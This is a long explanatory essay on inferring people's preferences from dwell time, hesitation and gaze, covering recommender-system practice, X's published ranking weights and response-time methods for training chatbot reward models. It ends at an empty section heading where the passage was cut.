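# Dwell time, hesitation and gaze as evidence of what people want

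## How a small behaviour becomes a claim about what someone wants

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, songs or products to show a person. Most of them learn from what people click, how long they stay on an item and what they scroll past. Some of this behaviour is deliberate, but much of it consists of micro-behaviours, which are small, mostly unplanned responses such as a pause, a delay before choosing or an eye movement. Researchers have begun to train AI models, including chatbots, on the same kind of evidence. Both uses require inferring what a person wants from a measurement, usually a number of seconds.

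Suppose a person scrolling through short videos spends a second or two on most clips but nine seconds on one of a road accident. The system logs the nine seconds, and over the next few days the person's feed contains more crash videos.

If the system is there to give people what they want, the change to the feed makes sense only if something like this argument holds:

1. The pause was a response to the clip.
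2. Wanting to see the clip caused the pause.
3. The person would endorse that want on reflection, which means roughly that they would stand by it when calm and informed.

Conclusion: the system should supply more clips like it.

The argument can fail at any of the three premises. Perhaps the person looked up to answer a question from the next room while the clip kept playing, and the pause had nothing to do with the accident. Perhaps the clip did hold their attention, but because it alarmed them, because the junction looked like one their sister drives through, or because the picture was so dark that it took several seconds to make out. Or perhaps the person did want to look, in the sense of feeling drawn to it, but would rather not have been. Ashton and Franklin (2022) describe a milder case, the guilty pleasure, in which somebody enjoys a film but wishes they didn't.

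These failures need different remedies. A motion sensor might show that the phone was lying on a table, but it wouldn't help with the guilty pleasure, where the person was watching and wanted to. Even when each step is fairly reliable, the chain as a whole can be much less so. If each premise held in eight out of ten cases where the earlier ones held, the conclusion would have support in about half of all pauses. The conclusion also involves a smaller jump, from wanting this clip to wanting others like it. Someone who wanted to know what had happened at that junction has now found out, and may not want to watch similar clips.

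A company that cared only about viewing time could forecast that more crashes mean more seconds watched, without inferring what viewers want. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predicting behaviour from working back to the mental state behind it, which it calls inversion. In its example, a "smart" pantry restocks itself by watching what its owner eats. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and keeps it in check by buying only a few small bags. The pantry detects how quickly the bags empty and orders bigger ones, then more of them. It may predict what the owner will eat very accurately while undermining the owner's effort to eat less.

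Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. An echo's return time can be converted into a distance only because physicists know how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Interpreting a log of pauses would require a comparable theory of how wanting, alarm and confusion each produce a pause. They conclude that more data alone will not solve the problem. That seems right for the second and third premises, but it is too strong for the first, because interruptions from the next room affect all clips alike and average out over thousands of viewings.

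### Feedback, choices and scores

Engineers usually sort the evidence into two kinds. Explicit feedback is a rating, survey answer, instruction or button press that a person deliberately uses to say what they want. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system records as a sign of preference, although the person did not intend it as a message. The nine seconds are implicit feedback, whereas pressing "Not interested" would have been explicit.

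Treating implicit feedback as preference relies on revealed preference, an idea from economics that assumes what people do shows what they prefer. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to build a theory of consumer demand from purchases. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another has revealed a preference for the first. But Samuelson's shopper has a budget, sees the prices and knows what is in both baskets. Someone scrolling through clips pays nothing for each one and can't compare it with the next, which they haven't seen yet. So a pause is weaker evidence of preference than a purchase, even for someone who accepts the theory.

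Many behavioural economists do not accept behaviour as a guide to welfare. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) criticise designers for assuming both that behaviour shows what users would rationally prefer and that it shows what will make them better off. They cite Netflix, where people tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but end up streaming lowbrow ones.

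AI developers have their own version of the inference. Value learning is the general term for any method by which a system infers what a person values from evidence such as choices, behaviour or statements. The usual tool is a reward model, a model that developers train to predict which outputs people prefer, and whose scores they then use to train another system. The training data are pairs. A person sees answers A and B to the same question and picks one. The reward model gives each answer a score, u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub>, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into a probability that the person picks A:

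P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u<sub>A</sub> − u<sub>B</sub>)))

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes doing this by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the answer a person chose. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. For this reason, another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value.

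The formula doesn't require A and B to be answers, or the choice to be deliberate. An engineer could enter the accident clip as the winner over a cooking clip that the viewer watched for one second. If crashes beat cooking in nine out of ten such comparisons, the gap between their scores settles near 2.2, regardless of why people stopped. Random slips shrink the gap because they favour every clip equally, but alarm doesn't shrink it because it always favours crashes.

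Deliberate choices are also imperfect evidence of what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people make preference labels under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable labellers may disagree, and that a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) adds micro-behaviours to this procedure. Fifty-nine paid online workers questioned chatbots about topics they had picked, while a webcam estimated where they were looking and the website logged their mouse activity, both about ten times a second. In one version of the task, workers saw two answers side by side and said which was better. Reward models that used only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, not much better than chance. A model that also used the gaze and mouse data reached 64%. Its accuracy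 fell to 63% without the gaze data and to 61% without the mouse data, so the mouse data helped more.

The team then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another language model scored their answers on a ten-point scale. The answers improved by 0.12 points with the text-only reward model and by 0.35 with one that used mouse data but no gaze data. Training on the workers' own verdicts, by a slightly different method, improved the answers by only 0.11.

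So these signals do carry information, though a model that is right 64% of the time is still wrong in more than a third of cases. The accuracy figure measures agreement with a verdict the worker gave on the spot, which bears on the second premise. It doesn't settle the third, because it doesn't show whether the worker would stand by that verdict later. The study also found that people read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one, which is a small problem for the first premise because some of the difference in reading time came from the page layout.

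### How much control a person has

Some behaviours are more voluntary than others. Pupil size is among the least voluntary, since people do not ordinarily widen their pupils by deciding to, and pupils also react to the brightness of the screen. The first fixation (a short period in which the eye rests on one spot) often lands before the person has thought about where to look, although they can look away soon after. Anyone can control their pausing and scrolling, but few people attend to these movements. Clicking involves a decision, though often one made with little thought, while giving a rating means stating an opinion.

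*Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy centre at Georgetown University, ranks signals from impulsive to deliberative. It counts resharing a link without opening it and liking a video without watching most of it as impulsive, and filling out a survey, bookmarking and writing a long comment as deliberative. Three more scales cover how much effort a signal takes, whether the platform infers the preference or the user states it, and how ambiguous the signal is. The taxonomy classes dwell time, the time an item stays on screen or is watched before the person moves on, as inferred and ambiguous.

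The scales give conflicting results for some signals. The institute classes a purchase as a stated preference but also as ambiguous, because people buy on impulse. It gives long watch time as an example of a deliberative signal, but its examples of impulsive behaviour include scrolling a feed for long periods. An hour spent watching crash clips at midnight could therefore count as either. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of questions to ask about a signal than as a way to measure one.

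Designers still have good reasons to want the less voluntary signals, which are plentiful and cheap to collect. Everyone who watches a clip produces a dwell time, whereas Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1–3% for the share of chatbot users who ever press thumbs up or thumbs down. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) notes that a search engine can collect implicit feedback in bulk at low cost without burdening anyone, but adds that this feedback is noisy and can be biased.

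Behaviour can also be more honest than what people say. People are polite to software and like to look well-read, so someone may give a worthy documentary five stars and switch it off after ten minutes. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), discussing how a small language model might learn from its users, says "Actions carry no courtesy": a customer who thanks the assistant and gives up still hasn't bought anything.

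Signals ranging from pupil size to ratings differ in how hard they are to fake. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin and Xiaohongshu. To steer their feeds, 20 of them deliberately ignored or swiped past posts, 14 deliberately clicked and four deliberately lingered. One woman swiped past posts that bored her instead of pressing "Not interested", because she thought that if many people pressed it, the post might never reach those who needed it. The interviewees were active users, mostly aged 18 to 25, so the proportions may not hold for everyone. But once people know that a system measures viewing time, they sometimes use that time to steer it, and a designer who assumes the behaviour is unplanned will misinterpret it.

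Pupil responses are harder to steer in this way because people have little control over them. The same lack of control makes them poor evidence for the third premise, since a response that someone could not have held back does not show that they stand by it.

### The early case against behaviour alone

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, made an early and direct criticism of inferring what people want from what they do. They used "behaviourism" to mean a set of habits in their own field: preferring implicit feedback to ratings, judging a system by experiments on user activity, and ignoring what people say they prefer when it conflicts with what they do. One of their examples came from a 2014 talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure, whether people watched films, could not distinguish a user who got value from the service from one who was addicted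 to it.

Ekstrand and Willemsen saw two possible explanations for a user saying one thing and doing another. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case behaviour is the better guide. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case recommendations based on it will entrench it. The log looks the same in both cases. Three of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu, for privacy or to avoid addiction, and all three eventually switched it back on because the feed had become dull. One man came to think that personalisation saved him time, which fits the first explanation. For someone who had switched it off to avoid addiction, switching it back on could equally mean that the plan had failed.

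Ekstrand and Willemsen conceded that implicit data predict future behaviour very well, and they repeated the judgment of Xavier Amatriain, who had worked at Netflix, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always". They were interested in the exceptions, such as when someone wants to eat better, change their taste in music, or thin out a feed full of posts they read only to get angry. In these cases, they wanted users' stated wishes to count alongside behavioural data and the designer's own judgment. Some of their suggestions were modest, such as a "must read" flag for posts by chosen friends.

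Their paper is an argument with examples, and it has little evidence that asking people improves recommendations. Its main example is Buzzr, a news recommender that did better when it took account of the feeds users had subscribed to. Morewedge and colleagues share the complaint about behaviour, but they point out that asking also has limits, because people often cannot explain their own preferences. They recommend models that combine the two kinds of evidence rather than a complete switch to surveys.

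Ekstrand returned to the subject nine years later with two colleagues. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025), in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, found that recommender research still treats behaviour as truth, and that well-known ranking methods assume a handful of clicks gives the real order of a person's preferences. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) likewise describes accuracy at predicting clicks and similar behaviour as the dominant test of a system. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and relies instead on economic theory that behavioural scientists and philosophers have spent decades criticising. If they are right, a system could predict every pause correctly and its designers would still need an argument that more of the same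 is good for the viewer.

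## Dwell time: what lingering on an item measures

Software has to mark when the pause on the crash clip began and ended before anyone can interpret the nine seconds, and two careful engineers could get different numbers from the same pause.

### From a pause to a number

A company can measure dwell time on the person's device or on its own servers. A client clock is code in the app or browser that records when an item comes into view, when the person switches to another tab and when the item leaves the screen. A server clock uses the times of requests to the company's servers. If someone opens an article at 9:00 and another at 9:03, the server logs three minutes for the first, even if the reader spent two of them on email. It records no end time for the last article of a visit, because no further request arrives. The client clock is more accurate, but it needs working code on every device,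 and its last message can get lost when someone closes the browser.

*Beyond Clicks* (Yi, Hong and colleagues, 2014) describes how Yahoo turned dwell-time logs into training data for its news recommendations. Yahoo used timings from both the browser and the server, with the server's rougher estimates as a substitute. In a scrolling feed, two posts can share the screen, so engineers have to pick a rule, such as counting time only while at least half of a post is visible.

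The raw times then need cleaning. Most visits are short and a few are very long, so a phone left on a table for an hour can outweigh hundreds of ordinary reads. Engineers can cap the longest times, or take logarithms so that going from 10 to 20 seconds counts as much as going from 100 to 200.

The next problem is that a minute on a phone and a minute on a desktop may not mean the same thing. Yi and colleagues compared each dwell time t with others from the same context, meaning the same kind of device and content. If μ is the average of the logged times in that context and σ is their standard deviation (a measure of spread), then

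z = (ln t − μ) / σ

gives the number of standard deviations by which this visit was longer or shorter than usual. They then converted z back into seconds on a common scale.

Suppose a typical article visit lasts 40 seconds on a phone and 60 on a desktop, and σ is 0.8 for both. An 80-second phone visit is twice the typical length, which gives a z of 0.87. The system treats it as equivalent to a 120-second desktop visit, which is also twice the typical length. An engineer can adjust for article length in the same way, by comparing long articles only with other long articles.

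This assumes that the difference between contexts has nothing to do with what people want. If readers save the articles they care about most for the desktop, the calculation also removes some of the effect of their preferences.

Yi and colleagues tested the result by training ranking models on clicks, on dwell time, and on clicks weighted by dwell time. Weighted clicks worked best, though only modestly better than clicks alone. The researchers judged the models by readers' behaviour, so the test supports using dwell time to predict what people will do, but it doesn't show whether they were glad to have done it.

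Facebook explained in *News Feed FYI: Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015) that someone might spend ten seconds on a post because they enjoyed it or because their internet connection was slow. It therefore looked for posts on which a person spent much longer than on most others in their feed. This comparison helps with slow readers and slow phones, but not with a single picture that takes a long time to load.

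Some systems reduce dwell time to a yes or no. In *Reweighting Clicks with Dwell Time in Recommendation*, Xie and colleagues (2022) define a "valid read" as a click after which the reader spent enough time on the item, which filters out many clicks on misleading headlines. Search engineers have long used 30 seconds as the cut-off for a satisfied click, though someone who wants to know when a shop closes may be satisfied in four. In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) found that no single cut-off suits every page, because the time that indicates satisfaction depends on the page's topic, its length and how hard it is to read.

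### Longer videos collect more seconds

Length distorts dwell time more with video. Suppose a person watches a 30-second clip to the end and gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute. The abandoned video has twice the dwell time. Researchers call this duration bias. A system trained on raw dwell time will favour long videos, which then collect even more dwell time because more people see them.

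Using the share of the video watched overcorrects in favor of short videos. The clip then scores 100% and the long video 10%, even though a five-second clip may finish before the viewer has decided whether to swipe.

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) proposed a better method in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* and deployed it on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They group videos of similar length and train a model to predict where a viewing would rank by watch time within its group. For example, watching one minute of a ten-minute video might rank above only 20% of viewings in its group, while watching all of a 30-second clip might rank above 80%. The method then converts the predicted rank back into seconds.

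Because of that last step, long videos can still score higher. Zhan and colleagues wanted to stop length from distorting which videos the system shows, but they regarded the extra time a long video naturally takes as real and kept it. A designer who wanted to know which video people preferred, rather than which would occupy them longer, could skip that step and use the rank. Even the rank is imperfect, since some videos are long because their makers know that viewers want more of them. Zhan and colleagues report that the change increased video consumption on Kuaishou. The increase is good evidence of better forecasting, but a system that exploited compulsive viewing more effectively could produce the same result.

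### How X adds seconds to its ranking

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of how it uses dwell time. It released the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The official repository is xai-org/x-algorithm on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its introduction, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes the system as it stood after an update on 15 May. A model named Phoenix takes in a user's past activity and predicts how likely they are to take each of a range of actions on a post. The introduction lists 15, among them liking, replying, dwelling, pressing "not interested" and blocking the author. A second step multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

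Score = Σ weight<sub>i</sub> × P(action<sub>i</sub>)

Actions such as liking have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones.

The May introduction gave the formula without the weights, which X published in August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Two of the predictions concern dwell time. The prediction of whether the person will dwell at all has a weight of zero, and the prediction of how long they will stay adds 0.004 per second.

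X has not published everything an outsider would need to check its rankings. *What's missing*, a set of anonymous notes on the release, lists omissions that include the live Phoenix model's trained parameters and the way X builds each user's history. Without these, outsiders can't tell how many seconds the live model predicts for a given post, even though they can see how much weight the formula gives each predicted second.

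The August weights are enough for a small example with two original posts from accounts the user follows. In this example, the predictions for the two posts differ only in likes and dwell time.

| Post | Chance of a like | Predicted dwell time | Score from likes and dwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash video | 2% | 90 seconds | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.004 × 90 = 0.37 |
| Friend's photo of a new dog | 60% | 10 seconds | 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.004 × 10 = 0.34 |

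The crash video ranks first, although the user will almost certainly not like it and will probably like the photo. At these weights, each extra second of predicted dwell time makes up for 0.8 percentage points of like probability.

Only a large gap in viewing time produces this result, and other parts of the system can easily reverse it. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which would lower the crash video's score to 0.28 if it came from such an account. "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2 in August, so one extra chance in a thousand that the user would press it on the video would also put the photo first. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions against treating the weights as an exchange rate between behaviours, because their effect on a real feed depends on the range of predictions the model produces.

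The weights also change. Peter Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model, tracked them into early December 2026. His *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* now lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". If the weight per second is still 0.004, the photo now beats the crash video by 0.46 to 0.37, though neither the user nor the posts have changed. Mick also lists a weight of 0.385 for opening a post and staying at least ten seconds, which is much like a valid read. The system also predicts whether the viewer will finish a video, but he lists no current weight for that prediction.

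X may soon rely more on reading time. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 21 October 2026) reported that Musk planned models to better predict how long people view posts and which posts they read to the end. It was unclear how much the models would change the feed.

Adding every reaction into one score lets enough of one reaction make up for a complete lack of another, and better predictions would not change that. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, call this "engagement fungibility". They focused on likes and reposts, which take one tap, making up for a lack of replies and quotes, which take some thought. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies were 33% of the engagement with posts that linked to low-credibility sources, compared with 46% for posts that linked to high-credibility sources and had the same total engagement.

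Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts would spread under different scoring rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the system predicted enough replies and quotes worked better. This was a simulation of an older system, and Li and Gao did not classify dwell time as either fast or thoughtful. But the same objection applies to dwell time, because a weighted sum cannot require that a post that holds people's attention also be one they would like, save or recommend. Judging by its title, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), on an audit of X feeds against users' values, found that the feeds did not match those values.

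### Why else people linger

The argument from pauses to preferences first assumed that the pause is a response to the item. A timer on the user's device can detect that someone has switched to another app, but not that they have put the phone down and gone to answer the door. Such interruptions average out only if they affect all items equally, and some items are much more likely to be left running unattended. A three-hour music stream can run while its listener cooks, showers and takes a phone call, but people don't leave a photo of a dog open in the same way. Collecting more data won't remove this error, because it consistently inflates dwell time for the same kind of item.

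The second premise, that wanting caused the pause, can be false when the item is hard to follow. A badly written page takes longer to read than a clear one, which is why Kim and colleagues had to take readability into account. People also linger when they are lost. In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) studied long web searches in which people entered many queries and opened many results. Some people were exploring a subject, while others could not find what they needed. The researchers could often tell the two groups apart by using evidence besides session length, such as the topic and how the queries changed.

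Alarm and disgust can also hold attention. In *Looking at Pictures* (1993), Lang, Greenwald and colleagues let people view photographs for as long as they liked while recording their bodily reactions. People tended to look longer and sweat more when a picture aroused them more strongly. Whether they found the picture pleasant was largely separate from this, and was reflected in the activity of their facial muscles. Viewing times alone would not have been enough to identify which of the long looks were at pictures people enjoyed. The experiment used still pictures in a laboratory, with no feed to return to, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a phone.

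Morbid curiosity is a harder case, because the person does want to look. In *Choosing the Negative*, Oosterwijk (2017) gave people brief previews of images and let them choose whether to see more. People often chose images of death, violence or harm, though they could have avoided them. When someone like this stops at the crash clip, the second premise holds, but the third is in doubt. They may think it worth knowing what such things look like, or they may wish they had scrolled on.

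*Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks from Upworthy, a news site that had tested different headlines for the same story on randomly chosen readers. For a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. Because the story was the same and readers were assigned at random, it is fairly safe to say that the words caused the extra clicks. But the effect is small, and clicks measure what people opened rather than how long they stayed, so this is only indirect evidence about dwell time.

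People who make posts can also design them to hold viewers longer. A video that promises a surprise at the end, or a caption that takes 15 seconds to get to the point, gains dwell time from viewers who are only waiting. Mick describes labels that X attaches to posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and thinks these posts probably now lose the points for those actions. He lists no such label for posts that stall.

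### Lingering on purpose

The pauses described so far were unplanned, but some of the people Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed deliberately lingered on posts or swiped past them to steer their feeds. Interviews can't measure how much people change their behaviour when they believe a system is tracking it.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behavior to influence what they are recommended. They built a music player, told participants different things about how its recommendations worked, and recorded how long they listened and which songs they liked or disliked. Participants who heard that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used dwell time. Participants also seem to have adjusted their listening times strategically. The researchers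 also varied the incentives, and concluded that participants were not mainly trying to please the experimenter.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did this kind of thing in ordinary life. Some ignored content they liked because they didn't want the platform to flood them with it. A system would count that quick skip as dislike, even though the person still wanted to see such content occasionally.

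A deliberate pause is in one way better evidence than an unplanned one. The person has thought about what they want to see in future, so the pause provides some evidence about the third premise, while an involuntary pause provides very little. They are in effect giving explicit feedback through a channel designed for implicit feedback. However, the log does not show which pauses were deliberate.

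Steering of this kind is partly a response to poor controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which analysed the 2023 release, welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by teaching the system what they didn't want. It considered clearer explicit controls far better, though. Publishing the weights gives users only limited help. The 55.72 penalty for "not interested" applies to a prediction rather than to the press itself, so users can only guess how much one press will change the next prediction.

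### Where dwell time works

Dwell time can still be useful. Morita and Shinoda (1994) had eight people read online discussion groups for six weeks and rate the articles. Readers spent longer on the articles they found interesting, and article length had surprisingly little to do with reading time. They had chosen to open what they read, and the system was not designed to hold their attention.

Kelly and Belkin (2004) got a less encouraging result in *Display Time as Implicit Feedback*. They followed seven people for 14 weeks as they used computers for their own purposes, and asked them to rate the documents they had viewed. Display time had no general relationship with how useful people found a document, and it varied greatly between people and between tasks. Both studies were tiny, but the second was closer to ordinary life, and it suggests that dwell time works best when the system takes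 into account who is reading and why. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' search model predicted satisfaction better than simpler uses of dwell time because it took into account the kind of page.

Dwell time is also a useful check on clicks. If a thousand people open an article with an exciting headline and most leave within three seconds, the headline probably misled them, and a system that counted only clicks would miss this. Short visits are often easier to interpret than long ones. Some people leave quickly because they have found what they needed, such as a shop's closing time, and a few do so to influence what their feeds show them, but confusion, alarm and leaving the screen unattended all tend to lengthen a visit. A designer could therefore reasonably treat a very short dwell time as evidence against an item and a very long one as much weaker evidence for it.

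Meta's recommendations show that behaviour can reveal much about people's interests, but that dwell time alone falls short. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that infers interests from a person's activity, lists them in plain words and lets the person add or remove them. In 7,261 ratings, 393 users judged about 88.5% of the listed interests accurate. The system draws on more than viewing time and discards interests with too little support, so this figure somewhat overstates what dwell time alone can reveal.

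The results differed for interests people had declared themselves. On Instagram's short videos, recommendations that matched a declared interest drew more explicit positive feedback than others, but about 10% less dwell time and more quick skips. Guo and colleagues did not assign videos at random for this comparison, so part of the gap could come from shorter videos, or from a system that is still poor at finding good videos on a new topic. People may also declare interests they would like to have and then find the videos dull, as with the highbrow films on Netflix watch lists, but the extra positive feedback counts against this being the whole explanation. In this comparison, a system that ranked by dwell time alone would have given a lower rank to the videos people had asked for and were more likely to say they liked.

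## Hesitation: what a slow choice measures

A paid worker sees two chatbot answers and takes six seconds to pick one. Later she looks at a recommended jacket for six seconds and scrolls on. The two delays are evidence of different things, though most people would call both hesitation. The first delay is a response time, the time between seeing the options and choosing one, and it may reflect how evenly matched she found the answers. The jacket was the only item to consider, and she may have paused because the listing didn't mention the fabric or because it looked like an advert.

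Psychologists have a detailed mathematical theory of response times, and AI researchers have recently applied it to reward models. Hesitation over a single recommendation has less theory behind it, and most of the evidence about it comes from surveys and platform data.

### The drift-diffusion model

Roger Ratcliff proposed the drift-diffusion model in 1978 to explain how people retrieve memories. Applied to preferences, it treats a person choosing between A and B as gathering evidence until they have enough to decide.

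The running total of evidence starts at zero and moves towards A or B from moment to moment. Part of the movement is random. The rest is a steady drift, v, equal to how much the person values A minus how much they value B. They pick A when the total reaches a barrier at +a, and B when it reaches −a. A more cautious person has a higher barrier, so they need more evidence before deciding. In some versions, the drift also depends on where the person is looking.

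If the random part has a variance of one per second, the model gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. If v is zero, the mean time is a². The first formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2av, so an engineer who throws away the times is left with an ordinary reward model.

To combine the two, count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The average choice is then tanh(av), and dividing it by the mean time cancels the tanh:

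mean choice / mean time = v / a

With a barrier of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Drift v | Chance of choosing A | Mean choice | Mean time in seconds | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |

As a preference gets stronger, choices reveal less about how strong it is. Raising v from 2 to 4 increases the chance of choosing A from 98.2% to 99.97%, a difference that would take well over a hundred choices to notice. The mean time falls by about half, from 0.48 seconds to 0.25, which is much easier to detect.

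Differences in caution complicate comparisons between people. Someone with a barrier (a) of 2 and a drift (v) of 0.5 chooses A 88% of the time, just as often as someone with a barrier of 1 and a drift of 1, but takes about three seconds instead of 0.76. Dividing choice by time gives 0.25 for the cautious person and 1 for the other, a fourfold difference, although the other person's preference is only twice as strong. With enough repeated choices, an analyst can correct for this. The choices give a × v, the division gives v / a, and the product of the two is v². For the cautious person, that is 1 × 0.25, whose square root is the correct drift of 0.5.

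A recorded response time also includes the seconds a person spends reading the options and moving the mouse. Researchers call this non-decision time and usually subtract a constant for it.

### Adding response times to reward models

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this model to machine learning systems that choose which questions to ask. In one example, an online shop's customers skip almost every product. The skips all look the same, but a quick one suggests that the customer was never going to buy the product, and a slower one suggests that they were tempted. The method divides mean choice by mean response time for each comparison, then fits a formula that predicts these ratios from the options' features. The system has to find a person's favourite option within a fixed total answering time.

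On data from three experiments, using response times along with choices led to fewer mistakes than using choices alone. One experiment had 42 people choosing between food gambles, and another had 31 people choosing snacks. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each person's past behaviour, then used the fitted model, rather than the people themselves, to generate answers and response times for the system's questions. The test therefore couldn't show what happens when people depart from the model.

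Most comparisons in chatbot training data appear only once or a few times, too few to give a reliable mean response time for each pair. A second model can predict the mean times, but its errors then distort the estimated preferences. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training objective in which small errors of this kind nearly cancel, so halving them cuts their effect to roughly a quarter. They proved that, for linear reward models, the error in the estimated preferences grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences when only choices are used, but far more slowly with their method. All their tests used simulated choices and times. For Pick-a-Pic, a collection of images with real people's preferences, they used an existing scoring model in place of people.

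Labellers also disagree. Suppose that 60% of them prefer answer A with a drift of 1 and 40% prefer answer B with a drift of 2, all with a barrier of 1. A wins about 54% of the choices, so a standard reward model ranks it first. But the average preference favours B by 0.2, because B's supporters care twice as much. This difference in intensity shows in the response times, which average about 0.53 seconds for choices of B and 0.76 seconds for choices of A.

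Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) proved in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that choices and response times together can recover this average even if each anonymous labeller answers only once. Their method gives quick choices more weight. They present it as a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule based only on rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

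The proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier. Among the 42 people in the food-gamble data, Li, Zhang and colleagues estimated barriers from about 0.7 to 2.5. With a drift of 1, a person with the lowest barrier would take about 0.4 seconds to choose, and a person with the highest would take about 2.5. If we assumed they were equally cautious, we would infer that the faster person cared much more and give that person more influence over the average. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for unequal barriers, but their main result does not cover this case.

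### Results with real response times

Echenique and colleagues also tested their method on about 13,800 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated average preference with the average of preferences estimated separately for each person, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction. Choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement, and adding response times raised the score to 0.998. The average they compared against was also based on what people chose, so anyone who took the money today and regretted it tomorrow (economists call this present bias) shifted it towards impatience.

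Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, got a larger gain on a harder problem, which was to predict a new person's next choice from a few earlier ones without retraining the system. They proved that a simplified version of the system, given only choices, makes errors for some new people that no amount of data can remove, and that adding averaged response times removes these errors. In simulations with the language model GPT-2, response times raised accuracy on an unfamiliar type of person from 69% to 88% but slightly lowered it on familiar types.

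The gain was smaller on real choices and response times from the same 42 people who chose food gambles. Accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 63% to 71% with 16 example choices, and from 58% to 61% with only four. This is the most encouraging result with real response times, but it comes from one small laboratory experiment about snacks.

Results were worse for the kind of data that developers use to train chatbots. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each labeller's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones, without using the drift-diffusion formulas. It doesn't compare times between labellers, and it needs only the order of the times to be informative. In simulations it matched a standard reward model with 61–83% of the data.

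Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers had compared chatbot answers. Response times were not a useful signal of preference strength there. The researchers suspect that the recorded times included time spent answering MultiPref's extra questions, such as how strong the preference was and why. The method could still work on real data. When they instead ranked comparisons by how far labellers agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points.

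Reading time may be an even more general problem. Two answers totalling 400 words take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A 5% change in reading speed changes that by about five seconds, which is more than the decision takes if it lasts only a second or two. Choosing a snack requires no reading, so the success of response times in food experiments doesn't show that they will work for chatbot answers. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets do not record response times, so most developers couldn't check this with their existing data.

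### Strong preference or impulse?

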